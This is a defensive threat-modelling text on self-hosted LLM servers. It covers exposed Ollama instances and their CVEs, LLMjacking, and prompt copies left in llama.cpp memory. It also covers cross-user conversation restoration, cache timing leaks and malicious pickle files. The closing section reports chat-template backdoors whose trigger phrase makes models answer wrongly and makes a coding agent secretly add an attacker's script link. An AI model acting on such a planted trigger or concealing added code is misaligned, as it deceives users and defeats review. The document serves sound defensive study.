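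Nvidia's hardware partitions, called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), give each tenant separate memory channels. Lin and colleagues explain that tenants' data then never shares a memory bank, so one tenant cannot flip bits in another's model by hammering neighbouring rows. They infer this from the design and did not attack a partitioned GPU. MIG would not have stopped the container escape, which happened on the host, and it is unavailable on Nvidia's A6000.

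Confidential computing extends the TEEs described earlier for small devices to servers. Unlike the other boundaries in the table, it protects a virtual machine's memory even from the host's administrator. Lin and colleagues describe an arrangement in which Nvidia assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single protected virtual machine, so tenants no longer share a GPU. The host can still stop the virtual machine or deny it processor time, so a customer with strict deadlines needs a separate guarantee. The researchers again left attacks on this arrangement to future work.

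Giving each tenant a separate machine is the simplest boundary to understand, but it does not make untrusted code safe. The GPUBreach and GPUThor attacks can take over a single-tenant machine if the tenant runs a malicious program. Separate machines also would not help the medical device, which already has a single owner and has to reserve processor time for its model. Tenants on separate machines are still exposed to leaks through cached prompts if they send their prompts to one shared engine.

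The cost of giving each customer its own GPU depends on how much of one each customer uses. If the company's four customers each need 12 gigabytes, they fit on one A6000 with ECC off. Giving each its own card means buying four cards and leaving about three-quarters of their memory unused. Turning on ECC is much cheaper, but it wouldn't stop GPUThor, and the four customers would no longer fit on one card.

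The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers advise against sharing a GPU between tenants who do not trust each other. That advice is justified for the A6000. The company could give each customer their own card and virtual machine, with ECC and the IOMMU switched on, and share cards only among users in the same organisation who accept the remaining risk. If customers will not pay for whole cards, a server GPU with hardware partitions is a better choice than sharing an A6000 between them.

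## Ollama servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a free program that downloads language models and runs them on the user's computer. Other programs, such as a chat window or a code editor, send it prompts through a web interface that has no password. The design depends on a default restriction that lets only programs on the same computer reach this interface. Changing one setting can open it to the internet.

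Suppose a translation agency rents a server with a graphics card and installs Ollama on it to draft translations of confidential contracts. In the data flow diagram, the translators are an external entity, Ollama is a process and the model files are a data store. A trust boundary surrounds the server.

### One changed setting

By default, Ollama accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Requests from other machines never reach it, so Ollama's lack of a password matters only if the owner distrusts another program on the same computer.

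The agency's translators work on laptops, so the administrator changes the address to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama accept connections on all the server's network addresses. In an office, the router would usually still block requests from the internet. But a rented server often has a public address, so anyone can use Ollama as freely as the translators can unless a firewall blocks them. LeakIX, a company that scans for exposed services, reports in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) that Ollama gives no warning of this. If the threat register had included the assumption that only programs on the server could reach Ollama, the administrator would have had a reason to add a login before changing the address.

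Some owners open their servers without changing the setting. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Ollama's own example for Docker, which runs programs in containers, makes the interface reachable from other machines. Blocking the interface in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not help, because Docker routes the traffic around ufw.

Other software can also expose Ollama's interface. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how one Windows set-up of NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for AI agents, exposed Ollama to malicious web pages. The attack used DNS rebinding, in which a web page's domain name points first to the attacker's server and then to a local address, so the browser treats the local program as part of the same site. Researchers used the attack to plant lasting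 instructions in a model. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that Nvidia patched the flaw, CVE-2026-65105, in August.

Users have asked for a built-in password since October 2023. A contributor offered working code in 2024, but Ollama's founder turned it down and recommended putting a proxy in front of the server, arguing that organisations log people in by many different methods, which other programs already handle. LeakIX calls this negligence and compares Ollama to the databases Redis and MongoDB, which once accepted outside connections by default and suffered mass break-ins. The comparison is a little unfair, since Ollama already blocks outside connections by default. But LeakIX is right that many people will change the address and never add the proxy.

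### How many servers are open

The longest study is by Censys, which scans the whole internet, and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of scanning recorded Ollama 7.23 million times on 175,108 hosts (machines with a public internet address) in 130 countries.

Far fewer were open at any one time. In the scans, 36 per cent of the hosts appeared only once. The 13 per cent that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 hosts, accounted for nearly 76 per cent of the observations. Home connections often change address, so one computer may also have been counted as several hosts. The scans averaged about 24,700 observations a day. If they recorded each open host roughly once a day, that average is consistent with the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on a single day in September 2025.

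More than 48 per cent of the hosts advertised support for tool use. This means that their models can generate tool calls, but not that the owners have connected any tools. In Ollama, the application that sends the prompt normally supplies the tools and carries out the calls. SentinelOne treats advertised tool support as a sign that the hosts can run code and reach other systems, which probably overstates the danger.

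Published counts vary widely. The table adds figures from *Ollama Drama* (Censys, 2025), *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) and *Bleeding Llama* (Cyera, 2026).

| Source | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| insecurestack, citing Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 | One query on Shodan, a search engine for connected machines |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 | Hosts that appeared to run Ollama |
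| SentinelOne | Over 293 days | 175,108 | Every host seen at least once |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers that asked for no password |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | The same Shodan query as Cisco's |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | "Internet-facing" servers; no method given |
| Cornelißen, on a scan by Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 | Open servers |

The 300,000 figure may come from a broad search. *Vulnerable Ollama instances* reports that Shodan's product filter returned about 271,000 results in July 2025. Insecurestack's query on Shodan nine months later found less than a tenth as many. Insecurestack attributes part of the growth in its own results to better indexing by Shodan. The methods differ too much for the table to show whether exposure is rising or falling.

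Not every reachable server answers without a password. Censys removed about half of the 21,100 hosts it had found because they looked like honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. It then sent two harmless questions to the remaining 10,600, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

Servers that did not respond to prompts may still have been unsafe, because a slow model can make a request time out and some servers have no model to run. Tailscale notes that about 80 per cent of the servers Cisco found had no models available, but strangers could still upload models to them. The relevant count is therefore the number of servers that respond to prompts when assessing theft of computing time, and the number that let strangers add or change models when assessing tampering.

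Passwords seem to be rare on other AI software too. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that in a September survey of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2 per cent required a login at the web interface.

### Sizes that nobody checked

A GGUF file stores a model's weights in blocks called tensors, and records where each tensor's numbers begin and how many there are. Versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 used these values without checking them when converting a model to a different precision.

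If a file declared a tensor of one million 16-bit numbers, or two million bytes, but contained only 20 bytes of data, Ollama would read those 20 bytes and then almost two million bytes of neighbouring memory that it was using for other tasks. It would save everything it read as the weights of a new model. Most conversions round the numbers, which would garble the stolen data, but at least one kept every bit.

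The attacker could then have Ollama upload the new model to an outside server. Creating and uploading models are ordinary functions of the interface, and neither required a password. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the official record of the flaw, the leaked memory could include passwords for other services, the owner's standing instructions to the model, and other users' ongoing conversations. At the translation agency, the leak could expose clients' contracts, as well as source code if a coding assistant were connected to Ollama.

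A hash check on the agency's own model file would not have helped, because the attacker supplies a new file and doesn't change the old one. A STRIDE analysis is more likely to find the threat if the diagram shows both the model file coming in from a stranger and the new model going out. The outgoing flow is easy to forget on a server whose purpose is to answer prompts.

The repair is simple. Ollama now compares the declared sizes with the real size of the file before reading.

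The security company Cyera reported the flaw on 2 February 2026. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, dates the corrected version to 24 February, while MITRE's record gives 25 February as the date the flaw became public. The release notes described new features and did not mention security. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* recounts how Cyera's researcher warned Ollama that owners would not know they needed the update, then asked MITRE for a CVE number in March and received no reply. Another organisation, Echo, assigned one on 28 April. Hartmann and Indusface say the CVE record appeared on 1 May, but the record itself is dated 4 May. On either date, the fix had been available for more than nine weeks before a scanner that relies on CVE records could have alerted owners to it.

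Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network addresses by default. MITRE's record and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* both contradict this.

The official CVSS score is 9.1 (critical), based on a high loss of availability. Red Hat uses the same setting, although it describes the effect on availability as limited. Changing that setting to low reduces the score to 8.2 (high). An owner whose server is open to the internet should treat the flaw as urgent at either score. When the record appeared, the US agency CISA listed no known attacks using the flaw.

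*Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), from CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, covers CVE-2026-5757, which is probably the same mistake. It too describes unchecked tensor sizes, neighbouring memory copied into a new model, and an upload to the attacker. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera did, but could not reach anyone there. When it published the record on 22 April, eight weeks after version 0.17.1 came out, it wrote that no patch was available.

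If the flaws are the same, CERT/CC was mistaken about the patch. But they may be different, because neither record mentions the other and CERT/CC adds that an attacker might write to memory as well as read it. The agency should install the update and list CVE-2026-5757 in its register as probably fixed, but still keep strangers from uploading models.

### Crashes and unsafe updates

*CVE-2026-65315* (2026), published on 21 July by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar weakness elsewhere in Ollama's file reader. A malformed GGUF file of less than a kilobyte declares enormous lengths, and Ollama crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory. The flaw scores 7.5 under CVSS version 3 and 8.7 under version 4, and the advisory lists no fixed version of Ollama.

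Two weeks earlier, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama downloadBlob Improper Validation of Array Index Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026) had disclosed another way to crash Ollama, through the function that downloads models. The initiative had reported the flaw more than 13 months before and published it without a patch. Its only advice was to restrict who can interact with Ollama, which is reasonable advice for both crashes.

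Two flaws in the Windows version involve connections that Ollama makes, rather than ones it receives. Ollama regularly checks for updates, but it did not verify the signatures of those it downloaded (CVE-2026-42248). It also let text in the server's reply influence where it saved the file (CVE-2026-42249). An attacker who controlled the reply, perhaps by running a hotel's Wi-Fi, could combine the flaws to place a program in a folder whose contents Windows runs at every login.

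For the updater, the register needs entries under spoofing (a false update server), tampering (a replaced update) and elevation of privilege (the attacker's program runs with the user's rights). Listening only at 127.0.0.1 prevents none of them, so a travelling laptop whose owner never opened Ollama to the network was safe from strangers using the memory leak, but not from the updater's flaws.

Sources give different ranges of affected versions. The Hacker News reports that the Polish response team CERT Polska listed 0.12.10 to 0.17.5, while the researchers who found the flaws extended the range to 0.22.0. Hartmann extends it to 0.23.2, the latest release on 12 May 2026. Ollama's developers had added a fix to the source code the day before, but had not yet released it. Windows users need a later release that includes the fix, and should turn off automatic downloads until they have confirmed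 that their version has it.

### Six threats to the agency's server

| Threat | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A stranger sends requests, and Ollama cannot tell them from a translator's | A separate login for each translator |
| Tampering | A stranger replaces the model with one that mistranslates payment terms | Only the administrator can add, change or delete models |
| Repudiation | Someone deletes a model, and nobody can show who did it | A log that records the account behind each request |
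| Information disclosure | A stranger obtains a client's contract from memory, or copies a model that the agency trained | Updates; limits on outgoing connections |
| Denial of service | A malformed file crashes Ollama, or uploaded models fill the disk | No uploads from outside; limits on disk use |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger uses the graphics card without permission, or takes over the server through an old flaw | A login; updates |

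Ollama does not log requests by default, according to LeakIX. Even a list of IP addresses would not reliably identify callers, because several translators may share one address and an attacker can change theirs.

The old flaw in the last row is CVE-2024-37032, known as Probllama. Ollama fixed it in version 0.1.34, but in February 2026 LeakIX still found about 1,000 open servers running vulnerable versions. An attacker could use the flaw to gain full control of Ollama's container and often of the host. LeakIX argues that, without a login, anybody on the internet can exploit every future flaw in the interface as soon as it becomes known. This is the best argument for requiring a login, because it holds even if the agency keeps nothing secret on the server.

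Theft of computing time, often called LLMjacking, doesn't fit neatly into one STRIDE category. Elevation of privilege is a sensible label, because the stranger gains an ability the agency never meant to grant. But no check has failed, since Ollama lets every caller do everything. The theft is also denial of service if the translators have to wait longer, though on a lightly used server they might notice nothing. An analyst looking for ways to bypass access controls could miss the threat because there are no controls to bypass. It helps to compare what each caller can do with what the agency intended.

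### What strangers have done with open servers

The broadest evidence comes from the security company Rapid7, which read the model lists of the 7,675 open servers in its November scan. Cornelißen reports that 4,209 of them (54.8 per cent) showed signs that outsiders had accessed them.

Many of these signs were the names of models that strangers had told the server to download or create. If a server downloads a model from an attacker's address, the attacker learns that it accepts commands and can make outgoing connections. Rapid7 found such marker names on 3,091 servers. Some names dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners of those servers had presumably not checked their model lists for months.

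A server could show more than one kind of sign. The names "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" appeared on a total of 1,190 servers. These names belong to commercial models that nobody can download, so the models listed were probably small ones under false names. Rapid7 found encoded paths to password files and similar targets on 55 servers, in a pattern that resembled Probllama. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* stresses that Rapid7 only read the lists and could not tell whether any theft had succeeded. Rapid7 also warned that honeypots can distort such statistics.

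About 79 per cent of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud service. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could run up a bill on the owner's account without exploiting any flaw. Nobody knows how often this happens, because Rapid7 sent no prompts. In other cases, stolen access to cloud models has left victims with six-figure fraudulent bills, according to Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026).

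Two companies have observed attackers using models on exposed servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes someone who used an open Ollama server in June to run an automated hacking tool. The security company Sysdig could observe the server, and the tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could follow its development over two days. All the tool's targets were on private networks and appeared to be practice systems. Sysdig therefore had good evidence that someone had taken computing time, but could not tell whether the developer planned to attack real victims.

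Symantec's honeypot captured a more plainly criminal tool. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reports that the tool's operators told the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding new targets, stealing passwords and installing cryptocurrency miners. Their request included about 74 tool definitions, so they did not need a server with tools already connected. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them searches for open models or attempts to use stolen keys. The honeypot ran none of the attackers' commands, so this is evidence only of what they intended to do.

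Some criminals resell access to models on a black market that, according to Clark, had handled billions of stolen tokens by 2025. That trade grew out of stolen cloud accounts, so it is not evidence that anyone has resold access to open Ollama servers. If someone did, a false model name might help mislead customers. It might also let the server work with software that requests a commercial model by name. The tool in Clark's account requested three such models from Ollama.

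The owner may see very little of this. Clark notes that the visible signs would be an open port and a busier machine.

### What a login in front of Ollama fixes

The agency can set Ollama back to 127.0.0.1 and install a reverse proxy, a program on the same server that receives outside requests, checks the caller's login and passes approved requests on. This stops strangers from using the graphics card or exploiting the memory leak, the crash flaws and any similar undiscovered flaws in the interface. The proxy can also encrypt the traffic and, if each translator has a separate login, record who sent each request.

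The proxy should also refuse requests to create, upload or delete models unless they come from the administrator, since translators only need to send prompts. If the proxy forwards every request, a translator or someone with a stolen password could still exploit the memory leak in an old version of Ollama and read colleagues' work.

A proxy doesn't necessarily require a login. Cornelißen notes that in Ollama's documentation, the example configuration for nginx, a popular proxy, only forwards requests, so the owner has to add a login. The owner also has to close the original port, or attackers can bypass the proxy.

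Programs already on the server can also bypass the proxy by calling Ollama directly, and the Windows updater's traffic does not pass through it either. The proxy does not remove prompts that ordinary use leaves in memory, or detect malicious behaviour inside a valid model file.

Attackers can also target the proxy. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a gateway to several AI services, in which intruders collected passwords and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway that holds the keys to many paid services may be worth more to a thief than one Ollama server. If the agency only needs to require a login, a simple proxy without those keys is safer.

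A private network for the translators would be better still, since the server would then accept no connections from the public internet. The agency should also allow outgoing connections only to the sites from which it downloads models. That would make it harder to upload stolen memory and stop the server from fetching a model from an unknown address.

To test the result, the administrator can try to reach the server from a mobile phone connection, without logging in. A failed request to Ollama's usual port does not prove the server is closed off, because more than a quarter of the instances Censys found used a different port. The test should cover every public address and open port, and the administrator should repeat it after any change to Docker or the firewall.

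## What a local model server keeps of its users' prompts

Suppose a family runs llama.cpp's server on a desktop, and each member uses it from their own laptop. The mother pastes in a letter about her biopsy and asks the model to explain it. No cloud company receives the letter, which is why the family chose this setup, but several copies of the text may remain after the conversation ends.

Her laptop sends the letter to the desktop in a web request. The server decodes the request, extracts the text and adds the markers that show the model where the user's turn begins and ends. It then splits the result into tokens. The engine computes the keys and values for the KV cache and generates an answer. Some applications also write the exchange to disk.

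### Four boundaries and a marked prompt

In *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (September 2026), Ibrahim and colleagues tested each of the four boundaries introduced earlier against one of the three attackers in their threat model.

| Boundary | Question | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model loading | Can a malformed model file compromise the engine? | A supplier of model files | No failure found |
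| Memory | Can anyone read a prompt after the answer is complete? | A program running under the same user account | Yes |
| Saved files | Does the application write prompts to disk? | A program running under the same user account | LM Studio did by default; Ollama did not |
| Separation of clients | Can one user learn what another asked? | A client with a valid login | Yes, in two ways |

The researchers put a new random identifier into every prompt and recorded which request carried it. Before sending the prompt, they checked that the identifier was absent from the memory or files they planned to search. Each identifier contained 122 random bits, so an accidental match was practically impossible, and any copy found later must have come from the request that carried it. Searching for an ordinary word such as "biopsy" would be less reliable, because the word might also be in the model's vocabulary.

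The tests used four models with 4 to 14 billion weights each and ran mostly on an Ubuntu computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. A collaborator reran the tests on another machine and reported matching results.

### Twelve million tests of the model loader

The model file comes first because a malicious one could take over the engine before anyone types a prompt. The researchers wrote about 100 malformed GGUF files with faults such as false tensor sizes. They also ran AFL++, a testing program that alters valid files and keeps the changes that reach new parts of the code. Two other tools checked for memory errors that might not cause a crash.

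llama.cpp rejected every handmade file. More than 12 million automated tests over 24 hours produced no crash and no memory error.

This is consistent with the Ollama memory leak described earlier, CVE-2026-7482, although that flaw also involved false tensor sizes. MITRE's record places the flaw in Ollama's own code for reading and converting GGUF files, whereas the researchers tested llama.cpp's code. They used Ollama only to study saved files and network traffic, in a version released after the fix. A threat register entry that says "GGUF loading tested" should therefore name the program and version.

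The result also doesn't show that the rest of llama.cpp is free of memory errors. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes ten flaws found by auditing its code. One affects servers that unload the model when idle to save memory. If a request arrives just before the model is unloaded, it can try to use memory that the server has already released. Feeding malformed files to the loader would not reveal this flaw, because it depends on two operations overlapping.

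### Thirteen copies of one prompt

After each answer, the researchers searched the server's memory and found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. They used a debugger to trace where the copies came from.

Some copies of the prompt came from temporary objects that the server created while decoding the request and preparing the prompt. Others were left behind when text outgrew the memory reserved for it, and the program copied it to a larger block and released the old one without erasing it. Linux's standard memory manager keeps released memory for reuse, so the old text can stay there until something overwrites it.

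The copies also stayed in memory after the server handled other users' requests. After 12 users had taken turns on one server, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them, and found 110 copies in about 10.8 megabytes of memory.

They then changed llama.cpp to erase some of the places where prompts collect.

| | Original program | With erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Readable copies | 110 | 78 |
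| Memory containing them | 10.8 MB | 3.4 MB |
| Users whose prompts were recoverable | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

The last row matters most because one surviving copy is enough to expose a user. The researchers took one snapshot of memory after each sequence of 12 users, so another run might expose ten or all 12, but partial erasure clearly did not solve the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is finding every copy of a prompt, because erasing the copies adds little overhead. Their measurements only partly support this. Erasing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6 per cent, but the cache holds numbers computed from the prompt, and they give no timings for erasing the readable copies stored elsewhere. They also list a Linux setting that overwrites released memory without changing the program, but do not report how well it worked. Trying that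 setting would be much easier for an owner than rewriting llama.cpp.

Using a graphics card did not remove the copies either. When part of one model ran on the card, the researchers found nine markers in the computer's main memory after a request, and all nine were still there after ten idle seconds. After two more requests they found 16. The main processor has to prepare the text whichever chip runs the model.

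They found no markers in the server's memory after they stopped it. The family could therefore limit the accumulation to one day by restarting the server every night. The text may still be in the memory chips, but Linux clears memory before giving it to another ordinary program.

### Prompts saved to disk

The next test covered Ollama and LM Studio, a desktop chat application built around llama.cpp. In LM Studio's default configuration, the researchers found their prompts as plain text in a log, including prompts from sessions several days earlier. After they turned off a setting called "logSensitiveData" and restarted the application, new prompts no longer appeared in the files they searched.

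No prompts were found in Ollama's files, and monitoring of 205 Ollama sessions showed no attempt to contact an outside server. LM Studio sent no prompts out either, so the problem with the log was confined to the local machine.

Turning off that setting may not remove everything. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined the August 2025 versions of the same programs for police and corporate investigators. The study recovered readable prompt histories from structured files and found that LM Studio keeps conversation logs in the user's own folders. The setting that Ibrahim and colleagues changed belongs to LM Studio's web server, so it probably does not control the history in the chat window. An owner who wants no record of prompts has to check both the server's records and the chat history.

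Disk encryption would protect these files from a thief who took the computer while it was switched off, but not from a malicious program running while the owner is logged in, because the system decrypts files for that program too.

### Opening someone else's conversation

llama.cpp's server keeps each active conversation in a "slot". It can save a slot to disk and restore it later, so that the engine does not have to process a long conversation again. According to llama.cpp's documentation, this feature is off until the operator chooses a folder for the saved files.

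Ibrahim and colleagues set up two users, each with their own API key, a password that a program sends with its requests. The first user saved a conversation containing a secret marker. The second user then asked the server to restore that conversation, and the server did so in all 200 trials.

The trials, 50 on each of four models, show that the choice of model doesn't affect whether the restoration works. They provide less statistical evidence than their number suggests, because the server either checks who owns a conversation or doesn't.

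The model did affect what the second user saw next. When asked to continue the restored conversation, the models repeated the secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen did so every time, Nemotron in half of its trials and Phi-4 only once. Phi-4's low rate offers little protection, because an attacker who has restored the conversation can keep asking about it.

Both API keys were valid, so a stronger password would not have helped. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation decides what that caller may do. The server checked that the second user had a valid key but not that the key belonged to the conversation's owner. To fix this, the server could store the owner's identity with each saved conversation and compare it with the caller's before restoring the conversation.

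The attacker also has to identify the conversation to restore. The researchers controlled both users and did not measure how hard this would be for someone else. In a family, an identifier based on a person's name would be easy to guess.

When llama.cpp's developers added the feature for saving conversations, they restricted saving to a permitted folder. This can protect other folders on the computer, but it does not separate one user's conversations from another's within the permitted folder.

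Ibrahim and colleagues say they reported the flaw to the developers, but they name no fixed version or CVE number, so operators should assume it is still unfixed. It is also unclear whether the project would accept it as a vulnerability. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* covers most of the server's code, but makes operators responsible for keeping tenants apart when they run several models in shared memory. The policy does not clearly address this flaw, which affects several users of one model.

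Tokarev and Itach say that the volunteers who maintain llama.cpp closed several of their reports of related flaws without a fix. When they checked build b9445 on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws they found were still unpatched, but they have published their own patches for those five.

One of the five flaws is also in the restore feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43629* (2026) explains that someone who can write to the folder of saved conversations could plant a malformed file there that corrupts the server's memory when the file is restored. INCIBE lists builds b4882 to b9058 as affected, but Tokarev and Itach also found the flaw in b9445, a later build.

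For now, operators with more than one user should leave the feature off. If they need it, they can run a separate server for each user, each with its own folder and key. Each server may need its own copy of the model in memory, and many home computers do not have room for that.

### Timing over a real network

A client can also learn about another user's prompt without restoring anything, because the shared prompt cache makes repeated text faster to process. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this speedup with 50 cached and 50 uncached requests for each model, first on one machine and then between a home connection and a remote server, where the network round trip averaged 78.4 milliseconds.

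In both settings, the server took longer to start answering every uncached request than any cached one. On one machine, the average wait was between 20 and 318 milliseconds for cached prompts and between 786 and 2,998 milliseconds for uncached ones. Caching shortened the average wait by at least three-quarters of a second, compared with the 117 milliseconds that *Governing the KV Cache* measured on an A100. The two experiments used different prompts and models, but the difference will generally be easier to see on a slower computer, because the work that the cache avoids takes longer.

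The researchers then simulated a less reliable connection by adding random delays to their measurements. Delays with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds made no difference. When the standard deviation was 1,500 milliseconds, an uncached request was slower than a cached one in only 63 to 68 per cent of random pairs for three models, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For Phi-4, the figure was still about 90 per cent.

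Some of the model names in the paper seem to be mixed up. Its table of waiting times lists a saving of 945 milliseconds for Phi-4, which is too small to remain so visible under that much noise. The 2,680 milliseconds listed for Gemma would produce almost exactly the result reported for Phi-4. The mistake does not affect the main finding.

The attacker still has to guess the text. For example, an employee who has the company's standard dismissal letter could fill in their own name and check whether a manager had recently asked the model to improve the same letter. The operator can prevent this by turning off prompt caching, but this makes long conversations slower for everyone.

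### What a program on the same account already has

The memory and file tests assume an attacker whose program runs under the same user account as the model server. Such a program can usually read the account owner's documents and may be able to record what the owner types. If the owner is the only person who uses the model, the copies of prompts in memory may add little to what the attacker can already take. They matter mainly for prompts that the owner typed before the malicious program arrived and did not save anywhere else.

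Some of the paper's examples also have less access than its threat model suggests. A browser extension normally runs under the browser's restrictions and cannot read another program's memory, although it might read the prompt directly from the chat page. A code editor add-on is a better example because it often has all the user's rights, but Ubuntu's default settings generally prevent an ordinary program from reading another's memory unless it started that program. The paper does not state what privileges its memory tool had, so the attack may need more access than the threat model allows.

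The case is much stronger when other people use the server. Suppose the family's server runs under the father's account, and he installs a malicious editor add-on that can read the server's memory. The add-on could already read his files, but now it can also read the mother's letter, even though she never saved it on that computer.

Running the server under a separate account would protect its memory and files from the father's add-on, but not from someone with administrator rights. Murtuza notes that Ollama's installer creates such an account on Linux, while on Windows it installs Ollama in the user's own folders. llama.cpp has no standard installation location, so the owner has to set up the account.

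Keeping old prompts in memory also makes other flaws more serious. If Ollama keeps them as llama.cpp did, its memory leak could have exposed earlier conversations as well as current ones. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test Ollama's memory, so this still needs to be checked.

### The family as tenants

The family share one system and expect it to keep some of their work separate, which makes them tenants, though they probably wouldn't use the word. llama.cpp's documentation advertises "multi-user support", and the server lets its operator create several API keys. By default, the server caches prompts, requires no key and accepts connections only from its own computer, so the father had to change the address it listens on before anyone else could use it. After that, it was no longer reasonable to assume that everyone with access was allowed to see everything.

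A data flow diagram of this server should show each family member as a separate external entity, with trust boundaries between them. The log and the folder of saved conversations are data stores. The server's memory should be one too, because it keeps prompts after the engine has finished with them. An engineer who draws the server only as a running process might consider whether someone could read a prompt during a request but overlook whether someone could read it the next day.

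The table maps the findings to STRIDE. Ibrahim and colleagues studied confidentiality, so the entries for spoofing, repudiation and denial of service come from the server's documentation and Tokarev and Itach's audit.

| Threat | On the family's server | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | With no key, or one shared key, anyone can pose as another family member | A separate key for each person |
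| Tampering | Someone plants a malformed conversation file and corrupts the server's memory | Allow only the server's account to write to the folder |
| Repudiation | Nobody can show who sent a request | A log that records the person and time but not the prompt |
| Information disclosure | Old prompts remain in memory | A separate account for the server; regular restarts |
| Information disclosure | An application writes prompts to a log | Turn off prompt logging; delete old logs |
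| Information disclosure | Response times reveal a cached prompt | Turn off prompt caching or use separate servers |
| Denial of service | A request crashes the server while it unloads an idle model | Turn off automatic unloading |
| Elevation of privilege | One user restores another's conversation | Leave saving off until the server checks ownership |

The last threat leads directly to information disclosure, but "elevation of privilege" points more clearly to the missing check. "Spoofing" would be misleading because the second user never pretended to be the first.

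The right countermeasures depend on how much the users trust each other. The family might reasonably accept the timing leak, since turning off the cache would slow the server every day to prevent an unlikely kind of spying. They should still turn off conversation saving and give the server its own account. In an office, the personnel department has stronger reasons to keep its prompts from other staff. Running its model on a separate computer would avoid all the leaks between departments described here.

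## Model files downloaded from public sites

A company that wants a coding assistant on its own computers usually downloads a model that somebody else trained, and several people may have handled the file before the company gets it. Developers typically publish the weights at full precision, and volunteers then quantise them and upload the smaller GGUF files that most people run. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

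In the data flow diagram, the model file is a data store inside the company, but its contents come from outside the trust boundary. An attacker can tamper with the file by adding code that runs when a program loads it, changing the chat template that prepares each prompt, or training harmful behaviour into the weights. The hash check suggested earlier for the small chat service does not detect any of these changes if they were made before the company downloaded the file.

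### Code that runs when the file loads

Many Python programs save models in the pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function, including one that starts other programs. Loading a malicious model may therefore give its author control of the user's account. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal passwords or open a remote connection for the attacker.

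*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious pickle files, but scanners check for a list of forbidden functions, so attackers can use functions that are not on it. PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a stricter loader that allows only a short list of approved functions. It could not load at least one model in 15.4 per cent of the popular pickle-only repositories tested, and some libraries turn it off to keep such models working.

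PickleBall works out which functions a legitimate model needs by analysing the source code of the library that made it. In a test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8 per cent of 252 harmless ones. That is a good result, but users whose harmless models fail to load will be tempted to turn the protection off. Attackers have also improved their methods. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) got malicious files past leading scanners and PyTorch's strict loader.

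Avoiding pickle altogether is safer. The SafeTensors format holds only weights, and independent auditors have checked its security. 8kSec's *Running Open-Source LLMs Locally for Security Work* describes GGUF as a data format that cannot run code. However, a GGUF file includes a chat template, which is a small program, so its safety also depends on the software that reads it. In 2024, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran these templates without isolating them, so a malicious GGUF file could take over the machine (CVE-2024-34359). Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw.

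### Extra instructions in the chat template

The chat template puts each conversation into the format the model was trained on, and the engine runs the template for every request. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to the templates of 18 models without changing the weights. When the user's message contained an ordinary phrase, such as "please answer precisely", the added lines inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

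The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions in each of four conditions: the original or altered template, with or without the phrase. Average accuracy fell from 90 to 15 per cent when the altered template was used with the phrase, and changed by less than two percentage points in the other conditions. The errors were hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

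In another test, OpenHands, a coding agent, used an altered model to build a web application. The code was clean in the five trials without the trigger phrase, but in the five trials with it, the agent added a link to the attacker's script and did not mention the link in its explanation. Anyone who opened the finished application would run that script.

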